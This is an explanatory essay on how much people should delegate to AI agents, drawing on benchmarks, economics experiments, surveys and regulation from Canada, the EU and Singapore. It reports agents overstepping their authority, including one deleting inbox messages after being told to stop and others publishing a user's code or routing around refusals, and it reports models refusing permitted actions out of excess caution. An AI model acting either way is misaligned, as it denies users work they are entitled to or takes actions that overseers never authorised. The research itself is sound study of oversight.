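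This is plausible, but the figures also fit a less encouraging explanation. Someone who has switched off approvals can stop a mistake only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention. The data don't show how many mistakes people missed. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. That is longer than Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watching a screen where little happens.

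Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Of these stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation.

Anthropic also analysed almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Claude made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is probably below 73%. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo.

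The company concludes that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the research on automation bias and approval fatigue also supports it. If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, a person who approved only irreversible actions would get about one request for every 125 actions, few enough to read. That would work only if the agent recognised those actions and stopped before taking them.

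### Whether agents ask at the right moments

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent is about to move a thumbnail image to the bin, where it will stay for 30 days. A matching scenario differs only in that the agent is about to delete the image permanently.

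There are 48 such pairs, 12 for each of four features. Most of the other 60 scenarios are checks, for example on whether models react to alarming words or to real risk. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times. The table shows how much less often the models chose to act when one feature changed.

| What changed within the pair | Fall in the rate of acting, in percentage points |
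|---|---|
| The user had not asked for this action | 78.3 to 100 |
| Nobody could undo the action | 16.7 to 63.3 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65.0 |
| Other people would see the result | −1.7 to 16.7 |

Every model became more cautious when an action was irreversible, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not respond to higher stakes in any of the 12 pairs. Yet it agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model did. A model can often agree with the annotators without weighing what matters, as Pochampally showed with a crude rule that looked for certain risky words and phrases. The rule agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

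The figures for stakes and reversibility are rough, because 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those 13 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes drops from 41.7 points to 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's rises to 100. The human standard is also weak, because it comes from three computer-science students who agreed only moderately. They were much less concerned than the models about actions that nobody had requested, and people like Ruth might set a very different standard.

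Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than when it had only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The reason is unclear. In the tasks, the models had to construct their own actions and were told nothing about permission, and some may have found a safer action that needed no approval. But deployed agents work in conditions much more like these tasks, so a developer who only asks a model what it would do may badly overestimate how often it will check with the user.

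Clear rules made a large difference. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested followed it 97.3–100% of the time, and their few mistakes with plain-language policies were all unnecessary questions. They did worse when the user left the boundary vague. These were short, artificial cases, though, and an agent can still break a rule in its instructions. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

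*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a test developed from 44 documented cases of this kind. In one of its 286 tasks, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it read an online forum but not post there. The agent finds the right fix, but also publishes the user's sensitive code in a reply. Four models worked on the tasks with three sets of supporting software, for 6,864 runs in all. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the set-up. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, since the tasks contained pressures that might lead an agent to exceed its authority.

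In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when somebody had planted an instruction to mislead them (17.6%). They overstepped slightly less often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9%) than when it wouldn't (20.8%), but that difference could be chance. In DelegationBench, most models did grow more cautious as the stakes rose. Perhaps models weigh consequences better when judging than when acting, but the two tests are too different to be sure.

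In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have prevented some mistakes, or more careful agents may ask more. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, whereas Yan's participants accepted at least 40% of such proposals. Real people would therefore probably benefit less from being asked. An agent can also ask about one thing and then overstep on another.

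Agents can also be too cautious, so telling them to ask about everything wouldn't solve the problem. Unlike AuthorizationBench, which counts only overstepping, DelegationBench also counts excessive caution. The models it tested held back in 19–29% of the scenarios in which the annotators would have acted.

### Fewer questions and firmer limits

Agents should save their questions for actions that are hard to undo or could do serious harm, and make those questions easy to answer well. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action. Ruth can judge the risk better from "Delete 212 files permanently, three of which have no backup?" than from "Allow this action?" The question should also match the possible answers. When Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a plain yes, the agents took the action after 97.5% of the simple permission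 requests but only a third of the questions about timing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that, for longer jobs, ask the user to approve a plan instead of every step.

Written rules help when they decide cases in advance, as "never delete a file that has no backup" and "book any refundable fare under €300" do. "Ask me before deleting anything" leaves Ruth with every decision she had before, and Yan's results suggest that she will approve most of them. Models are good at following rules like the first two, but the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents could respect every permission and still do more than anyone had asked. Agents also tend to look for another route after a refusal, so it is worth telling them the reason for it.

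If a program can check a limit, the program should enforce it outside the model. *SudoBench* (2026) also concludes this from its tests of how agents handle authorisation. A prepaid card enforces Ruth's spending cap no matter how the agent interprets her instructions. Such limits also reduce the number of questions agents ask. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission requests in Claude Code when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it could act freely but not reach anything outside. How well a sandbox protects the user depends on its settings.

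Making actions easier to undo often helps more than adding another question, because it doesn't require anyone to be alert at the moment of approval. If deleted files stay in a bin for sixty days, Ruth can miss a mistake on Monday and still fix it the following month. A dose can't be undone once a patient has taken it, so for the pill dispenser, her clinic has to rely on dose limits and on a doctor who really checks. To find out whether the doctor does, the clinic could use the "catch trials" that Zerilli and colleagues mention, in which somebody plants deliberate errors for the supervisor to find. It could slip a few wrong doses into the list she reviews, with no dispenser connected, and count how many she stops.

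## Which decisions people are willing to hand over

Ruth might want to choose her own flight even if the agent would choose just as well and she would catch none of its mistakes. If so, she values making the decision as well as getting the result. These motives are hard to tell apart by watching what people do, because someone who refuses to delegate may simply expect a worse result from delegating. Economists have separated them in laboratory experiments, though mostly without AI.

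### What the right to decide is worth

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) describes a two-part experiment. In the first part, participants played in pairs. The "principal" began with the right to decide and could hand it to the other participant, the "agent". Whoever ended up with the right chose one of two projects and how much effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely, but the person deciding had to pay for it. Without knowing the agent's plans, the principal named the lowest effort the agent would have to make for her to hand over the right. She also chose a project and an effort in case she kept it.

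At the minimum effort she names, keeping the right to decide and giving it up are equally attractive to her. Each option is then a gamble with known odds. Suppose that in one of the games she would choose an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points and gives a 50% chance of success. After that cost, she gets 195 points if the project succeeds and 75 if it fails, or 135 on average. If the agent decides, she pays nothing and gets 190 points for success and 100 for failure. An agent who chose an effort of 40 would bring her 136 points on average, so if she cared only about her average payoff, she would delegate at about that level. If she insists on 60, which would bring her 154, the right to decide seems to be worth about 19 points to her.

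But she may also have insisted on 60 because she dislikes risk or cares what the agent earns. The second part of the experiment deals with this. Bartling and colleagues showed the principals the same gambles again, in random order and without mentioning projects or delegation, and asked for the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of each. These payments reflect a person's attitudes to risk and to other people's earnings, but not the pleasure of deciding. The difference between them therefore measures what the right itself is worth:

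value of deciding = payment for the delegated gamble − payment for the gamble she controls

On average, the 69 principals valued the delegated gambles 16.7% more than the ones they had controlled, and 83% of them put a positive value on deciding. The gap was only 7.1% when Bartling and colleagues compared average payoffs instead. The effect does not seem to come from a belief that one's own rolls are luckier, because 91% of the principals would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves.

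When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the value of deciding roughly doubled too. It was lower in the games where the two players' interests conflicted most. Conflict gives the principal a better reason to keep the decision, but that reason concerns the result, which the method excludes from the value of deciding. Bartling and colleagues suggest that deciding is more pleasant when the choice is also good for the other person. If the same holds for software, Ruth may still want to decide even when an agent's goals match hers exactly.

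*On the economic value of decision rights* (Meemann, 2023) used a more direct method with 107 people. Participants set the odds that made two gambles equally good to them, then could pay up to 20 points (€1) to choose between the gambles themselves. They had nothing to gain by choosing, since they had just rated the two as equally good. They still paid in 52% of cases, and the average payment across all cases was 5.5 points, or about 27 cents.

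Twelve people never paid to decide. The other 95 paid an average of 7.7 points when the payoffs were high and 4.6 when they were low. They also paid slightly more when one gamble was much riskier than the other (6.6 points against 5.8), but this difference was significant only when Meemann presented the results as losses. In that version, she gave people 250 points and then took some away, so "high" payoffs meant small losses. People therefore paid less to decide when they could lose more, although they paid more when they could win more. Meemann suggests that they would rather not be responsible for a large loss. So people may not always want more control as the stakes rise.

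People generally paid about as much to decide for themselves about losses as about gains, except when a computer would otherwise pick a gamble at random. Then they paid 6.5 points for gains but only 4.5 for losses. When another person would otherwise choose, they paid at least 5.9 points on average for either. People seem more willing to leave a possible loss to chance than to someone else. Meemann did not test an AI agent, which is neither a random process nor a person.

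The delegation threshold should count the value people place on deciding as an extra benefit of asking them. With the refundable ticket, review prevented €0.36 of harm and cost €2, so the agent should have acted alone unless being asked was worth more than €1.64 to Ruth. The laboratory percentages are a poor guide to that value, because people may find it less satisfying to approve someone else's choice than to make their own.

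### What people would let AI do

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person saw one randomly chosen task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), if the AI could do all of it.

| Area of life | Average amount people would hand over (0–4) |
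|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Professional work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Apart from mental health, the averages for the areas are less than half a point apart, but individual answers varied a good deal. In personal finance, 17% of answers were for handing over the entire task and 19% were for handing over nothing.

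Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want "bounded autonomy", where the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". This preference is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. Participants gave 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do a task. They asked it to carry out the work in 48% of these answers and asked for help or guidance in 66%, with some answers including both. They explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did in only 8.8%. The share who want that control may be much higher, because the question didn't mention approval. The participants were also unusually keen on AI, with more than half using chatbots or similar tools at least daily.

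People are much more cautious when an AI would make decisions about a person. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July and August 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults about five decisions: whom to hire, who gets a loan, which students a college admits, which prisoners get parole, and which patients are treated first. For each decision, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final choice without human supervision, and 45–54% wanted no AI involved. Only 34% were willing to let AI even assist with hiring, and 26% with parole.

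This reluctance has not stopped people from using AI. The share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the Rutgers survey. Acceptance can fall even as a technology spreads. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* compares two surveys of about 1,500 Swiss residents each, one in early 2022 and one in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Averaged over seven kinds of decision, from detecting fake news to releasing prisoners, the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. The surveys can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, and they are now three years old. In the United States, overall confidence that AI will act in the public interest stayed at 46% between late 2024 and August 2026.

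### How much the stakes matter

Parole has higher stakes than a hotel booking, but the two also differ in many other ways. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, which dates from the Biden administration, describes an experiment that held more of these differences constant. About 4,000 people each considered one of four decisions: who wins a coffee-shop gift card, whether they get a bank loan, whether they can join a clinical trial, or whether they must pay a traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm to make the decision and told them how the two compared in price, speed, accuracy and use of private data. Participants could then keep their assigned decisionmaker or switch to the other.

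Overall, 52% chose the algorithm, but the choice depended heavily on practical advantages. When one option made many errors and the other few, 74% chose the more accurate one. When the algorithm offered a better price, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when the price was the same. People also tended to keep the option they were first given. Of those assigned the algorithm, 62% stayed with it, and 58% of those assigned a human did the same.

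Fewer people chose the algorithm for the traffic fine (44%) than for the gift card (56%) or the loan (58%). Stakes also seemed to matter, but their size can't explain the whole pattern, because a car loan is usually worth far more than a fine of a few hundred dollars. People may want a human to decide whether to punish them, perhaps because they hope to explain themselves. That would also fit Meemann's finding that people were less willing to let another person decide about a loss than to leave it to chance, but only if people want a human judge because they can plead with one.

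A chance to explain oneself was also important to people in Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Automation and Discretion*.

In one study, 43 people used a self-service kiosk in which a researcher secretly played the machine's part. Each person did a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a high-stakes one, applying for social housing. For some, the AI decided alone, for others a human supervised it, and for the rest a human decided with the AI's advice.

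Neither the stakes nor the arrangement had a significant effect on people's ratings, but each group had only about fourteen people, so the experiment could have detected only large effects. In interviews, participants said they valued human involvement as long as it was meaningful rather than symbolic. They wanted to describe their circumstances before the decision and to be able to appeal after it. Similarly, people in the United Kingdom felt less control over government AI when they could not challenge its decisions. Renewing a card mostly involves following rules, while deciding who needs a flat most requires more judgement, so even a clear difference in ratings between the two tasks would not have shown that stakes alone were responsible.

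### Whether people care about reversibility

None of these surveys and experiments varies reversibility by itself. The closest is Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, where 20 computer-science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They gave it five tasks and rated each one from 1 to 5. Two of the tasks suggest that stakes are not the whole story:

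| Task | Stakes | Trust in the agent | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Find the right version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the email task was that the agent sent the message without asking for confirmation. Yet they gave the agent a fairly good 3.7 for how well it did the task. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, where people are unhappy that an agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, even though it did the job well. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for someone to review it. The ratings don't measure regret directly, since a person can be glad an email went out and still want to see the next one before it is sent.

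The email was irreversible, but it also reached another person, and the agent sent it itself. In the assignment task, the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before submitting anything. Any of these differences could explain the result, as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge. They call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to outsiders separately while keeping the stakes the same. For example, an agent could send the same email to the same professor, with or without ten minutes to recall it. DelegationBench varies reversibility within matched pairs of scenarios, but it tests AI models and compares them with only three people. It is reasonable to suppose that people care about reversibility, but nobody has yet measured how much.

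### Matters of taste and personal meaning

A decision is subjective if there is no agreed standard for a right answer, as with choosing a restaurant. It has personal meaning if someone cares about making it themselves. The two often go together, as in Ruth's wedding toast, but not always. A crossword has one correct solution, yet someone who enjoys crosswords would gain nothing by having an agent fill it in.

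Schaap and Bosse compared investing, an objective matter, with dating, a more subjective one. In each of their three experiments, people chose between a human expert and an algorithm, either of which might offer better results, give them the final say over its decision, or both. In the first, they imagined investing part of their income, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. In the second, they invested a real £1 on the same terms. In the third, they imagined a dating service that found a suitable match with 75% or 95% accuracy. The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631. The table shows how far each advantage moved people's preferences on a seven-point scale.

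| Experiment | Better results | Having the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.1–2.4 points | 0.5–0.7 points |
| Investment of a real £1 | 1.9–2.0 points | No significant effect |
| Imagined dating service | 1.2–1.3 points | 1.7 points |

People cared much more about having the final say over a date than over an investment. The comparison between the two columns means less, because it depends on how large Schaap and Bosse made the advantages. They offered a return seven times as high, and a smaller advantage might have mattered less than the final say. Dating is subjective and personal, so the experiment can't show which of these made people want control. When investing, people had no significant preference for or against a human decision-maker, and in dating they only slightly preferred one.

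The survey by Wheeler and colleagues comes closer to measuring personal meaning on its own. They asked people how much they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the task. Those who worried more wanted to delegate less, even after controlling for the area of life, trust and other factors. The effect was small, at 0.08 points per step on the five-point worry scale, compared with 0.47 per step in trust. People who thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity were not significantly less keen to delegate it, after controlling for the other factors. Perhaps people mind losing the activity more than having an AI handle something important. But this is a correlation, and people who already dislike automation may also expect it to make life duller.

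### Why people's answers and choices differ

In the investment experiments, the final say mattered a little when the money was imaginary, but not detectably when it was real. People can ask for control over imaginary money without giving anything up. Schaap and Bosse also cite earlier research in which people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used it. However, the real stake was only one pound, and the difference between the two experiments is small enough that it could be due to chance.

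Bartling and colleagues also used real money, and their participants gave up some of it to keep control. The kind of control may explain the difference. A principal who kept the right to decide chose the project and the effort, while Schaap and Bosse's investors could only approve or cancel an investment someone else had selected. People may not value a veto much when they have little idea how to use it. But small powers can sometimes matter. Forecasters were much more willing to use a model when they could adjust its predictions by even a couple of percentiles.

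The wording of a question also changes the answer. Most people in the experiment that Brookings describes chose an algorithm to decide on their loan, while fewer than one in ten in the Rutgers survey would let AI make the final decision on loans. People in the experiment had to choose between a human and an algorithm for themselves and knew how the two compared, whereas those in the survey were judging what should be allowed and could choose to have AI assist or to keep it out. The two studies are also several years apart, and "AI" may sound more alarming than "algorithm". A person could choose the faster algorithm for their own car loan and still believe, without contradiction, that banks should not let AI decide everyone's.

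What people do is not always a better guide to what they want than what they say. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, so their use may not reflect a preference. The student who told OpenClaw to send an email later complained that it had not waited, which means the instruction alone did not fully show what the student wanted. Programmers who switch off approval requests may trust their agent, or they may just be tired of clicking. Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure. Wheeler and colleagues found that people would typically pay $15 for a one-off AI service at work and only $5 for one that helped with travel, although they wanted to delegate more of their travel. They may pay more for help with work because work earns them money.

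### Why acceptance does not justify delegation

The Brookings article gives two good reasons to take people's preferences seriously. The first is that democracies generally treat people as the best judges of their own interests. If someone prefers a cheaper algorithm that makes more mistakes, and only she will suffer from them, it isn't clear that anyone should stop her. The second is that rules that ignore what people want are harder to introduce. Bartling and Meemann's results add a third reason, because taking a decision away from someone can leave her worse off even if the result is just as good.

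The person who accepts a delegation is often not the one who bears the risk. A manager may be happy to let an agent reject job applicants, and Ruth to let hers delete her husband's tax records. Surveys have a similar limit. If 90% of the public approved of AI parole decisions, most of those people would never face one, and their approval would not show that a particular prisoner had been treated fairly. Brookings makes an exception for choices that harm others, and most of the decisions in the Rutgers survey affect someone other than the AI's user.

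People may also accept an arrangement they don't understand. Rutgers researchers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. Trust was one of the strongest predictors of delegation in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, but people can trust an unreliable agent. Companies can raise acceptance without improving the algorithm, by making it the default or lowering its price. In the Brookings experiment, 26% of people chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy when the two cost the same, and 42% did so when the algorithm was cheaper.

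For similar reasons, reluctance doesn't prove that a delegation is wrong. When people knew nothing about the accuracy of either option, 65% chose the human. If the algorithm is much more accurate, a patient who makes that choice could miss out on a correct diagnosis. She is still entitled to refuse the algorithm, because her consent matters even if she misjudges its accuracy. But her refusal isn't evidence that the algorithm would have harmed her, or a reason to withhold it from someone who wants it.

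Suppose Ruth agrees to let the agent set her dose because seeing a doctor costs €80 and the agent is free. She has given the agent permission, and agreeing may well be her best option. But her agreement doesn't show that the agent detects dizziness, that her clinic tested it properly, or that it was fair to make her pay for a human decision.

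## Rules that match human involvement to risk

People can accept an arrangement that protects no one, so some institutions set rules for how much a person must do. Most of these rules require a person to do more as the possible harm grows. Comparing the rules requires a way to describe how much the machine does.

### Scales of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which examined how operators could supervise partly automated submersibles from a distance. Parasuraman and colleagues later restated the scale's ten levels, roughly as follows.

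| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
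| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks, because the agent can now act without a person's approval. Suppose Ruth's agent proposes a higher dose while she is asleep. At level 5 the dose stays the same unless she approves the change, but at level 6 it goes up when the time runs out unless she has refused.

A single level of automation can't describe a whole system, so Parasuraman and colleagues gave each of their four functions its own. Ruth's agent could collect and analyse her readings almost entirely on its own, suggest one dose to her doctor, and release the pills automatically once the doctor agrees.

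They also advised designers to choose a level by first considering how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. Designers should then weigh how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Most official rules start from the consequences of a wrong decision and give much less attention to the effects on the person who has to carry out the arrangement.

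### Canada's points system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts the systems that federal departments use for administrative decisions into four levels. The table shows the requirements before the June 2025 amendment. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, that amendment strengthened transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring.

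| Level | Impact of the decision | Typical effects | Human role in each decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None required | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible and short-term | None required | Nobody in particular |
| III | High | Hard to reverse and ongoing | People can intervene along the way, and a person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
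| IV | Very high | Irreversible and permanent | Same as level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so a department must still follow it when an officer makes the final decision.

At levels III and IV, the directive protects process control but gives it to the official. If the department refuses a person's application for a benefit, she gets an explanation and information about how to challenge the refusal. How much real authority the official has depends on whether he sees more of the case than the system's summary.

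Departments find the level with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and a system reaches level III at 51% of the maximum, or about 86 points. Reversibility and duration are among the 20 questions about impact, which together are worth at most 52 points. So a system with the worst possible score for impact, and no points for anything else, would get 31% and be at level II, where no person has to make the decision. A system that could do so much harm would probably score points elsewhere too, such as for using personal data. But adding up points allows a low score in one area to offset a high one in another, so good data can offset irreversible harm.

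Another 41 questions cover safeguards, such as consultation, data quality and privacy. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for these, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, is at level III, but the deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is level II. Because of its safeguards, the department may then leave people out of individual decisions. That is reasonable if the safeguards make wrong decisions rarer or easier to reverse, but some, such as a careful privacy assessment, don't do either.

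Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. The best spending cap for an agent works the opposite way, since Ruth should tighten the cap when she understands her agent less well. But departments must repeat the questionnaire before a system goes into use, when they should know more.

### Two European rules

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as an automatic refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law permits them or the person has explicitly consented. Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* explains that even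 with consent or a contract, the person has a right to human intervention and can contest the decision.

Article 22 therefore gives process control to the person affected by the decision, which Canada's human-in-the-loop requirement doesn't. But that control comes late. If a bank's software refuses Ruth a mortgage, she can ask for an employee to review the decision, but someone else may have bought the flat by then.

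The rule also gives banks an awkward incentive to avoid it by adding a person, because it stops applying if an employee considers factors besides the machine's recommendation before deciding. European guidelines require that person's involvement to be meaningful rather than token. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator's 2025 guidance expects the employee to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out. The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder still to avoid in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

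The details may change. In July 2026, a separate proposal to amend EU data and privacy rules was still going through the legislative process, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by what people use them for, such as hiring, credit or border control, or by the product that contains them. The Act puts much less weight than Canada's rules do on whether a particular decision can be reversed.

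*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises Article 14's requirements. Overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its results correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its results and stop it "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

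Most of these requirements give the overseer powers, and none obliges her to approve each decision. They protect the process control of whoever runs the system. The requirement about trusting the system too much is unusual because it concerns the overseer's control over her own beliefs and attention. It is probably also the weakest, since knowing about automation bias doesn't stop reviewers from missing errors.

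Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match can lead to detention or deportation.

None of this binds anyone yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by the end of July 2026 and postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. If Ruth's pill dispenser counts as a medical device, the later date would probably apply.

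The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published a checklist for human intervention. The EDPS (2026) wants oversight to be proportionate to risk, with more formal and fail-safe procedures for high-risk processing and lighter ones elsewhere. It also warns that the effectiveness of oversight depends greatly on its design and on how people carry it out.

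### Singapore's guidance on agents

European and Canadian rules classify whole systems, which works poorly for an agent that can both organize a calendar and empty a bank account. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also considers individual actions. Its guidance on agents, launched in January 2026, builds on earlier instruments that Conventus Law describes as non-binding.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) bases risk on how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. A mistake is worse if the action is hard to reverse, which includes actions that create obligations to others, such as a contract or a sale. The agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task affect how likely mistakes are. The framework recommends that companies require a person's approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, or unusual for the agent, and for any that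 users have chosen to approve themselves.

All four protect process control, and the last gives some of it to the user instead of the company. Ruth could ask to approve every purchase over €100 even if the agent's maker considered €500 harmless. Including unusual actions is useful because nobody has to foresee them. In IMDA's example, an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. This may be neither costly nor irreversible, but it suggests that something has gone wrong.

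IMDA also pays more attention than most regulators to whether human approval works. It suggests letting people edit an agent's plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and requiring a written reason for high-risk approvals. Companies should track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret unless the company also plants errors for reviewers to find.

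Tencent, one of the companies in the guidance, shows how hard it is to apply a scale of risk. Its programming agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a type of command can last for a whole project, even though a command can do much more damage than an edit. CodeBuddy compensates by asking again when a command looks suspicious, so the user's protection depends on the software's judgement.

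### Three tiers

Researchers and companies have proposed simpler schemes, usually with three tiers. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches three existing labels to risk: human on the loop, in the loop and in command. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets how much authority the AI has at each level. Dayos, a software company that IMDA describes, sorts requests to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

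| Risk | Kandikatla and Radeljić | Liu and Xu | Dayos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A person supervises and steps in when needed | AI decides alone | The agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer later audits a selection |
| Medium | A person reviews and corrects the AI's decisions | AI proposes, and a person must supervise | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
| High | A person reviews decisions or, in critical settings, has ultimate authority | AI only gives support, and a person decides | The agent does nothing |

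The columns agree that people should do more as risk rises, but not on what people should do at a given level of risk. At Dayos, an agent that resets passwords needs the user's agreement and is subject to audits, while Liu and Xu would leave comparable work to the AI. Dayos bars the agent from handling requests in the highest risk tier, which make up about 10% of the total and include changes to security settings. The company plans to reconsider some of these as safeguards improve.

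The difference between "in the loop" and "in command" is also unclear in Kandikatla and Radeljić's examples. In the example of "in the loop", an AI selects candidates for a clinical trial and a researcher checks the selection. In the example of "in command", an AI predicts safety problems in a trial and a researcher approves, changes or rejects its recommendations. In both cases, a person reviews what the AI produced. The difference would be clearer if being in command meant deciding whether to use the system at all.

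They call finance highly sensitive, but for fraud detection they recommend supervision, which they otherwise reserve for low risk, because it doesn't slow the work down. Speed therefore affects the choice of tier, though it isn't part of the definition. Dayos handles this better because one of its three questions is whether review is feasible.

The drug company MSD has five levels, based on how much its agents can do by themselves, and the higher levels require an automated control as well as human oversight. According to IMDA, MSD is building a program that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't allow the higher levels of autonomy until the program is in place. The evidence on reviewers supports this approach more than it supports requiring another person's approval.

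### Loosening oversight as a record grows

Canada's levels and the EU's categories stay the same however well a system performs. A rule could instead reduce human involvement as experience grows. Suppose a regulator lets an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that people put on their skin, and oversight has three stages:

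- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a doctor checks a sample each week.

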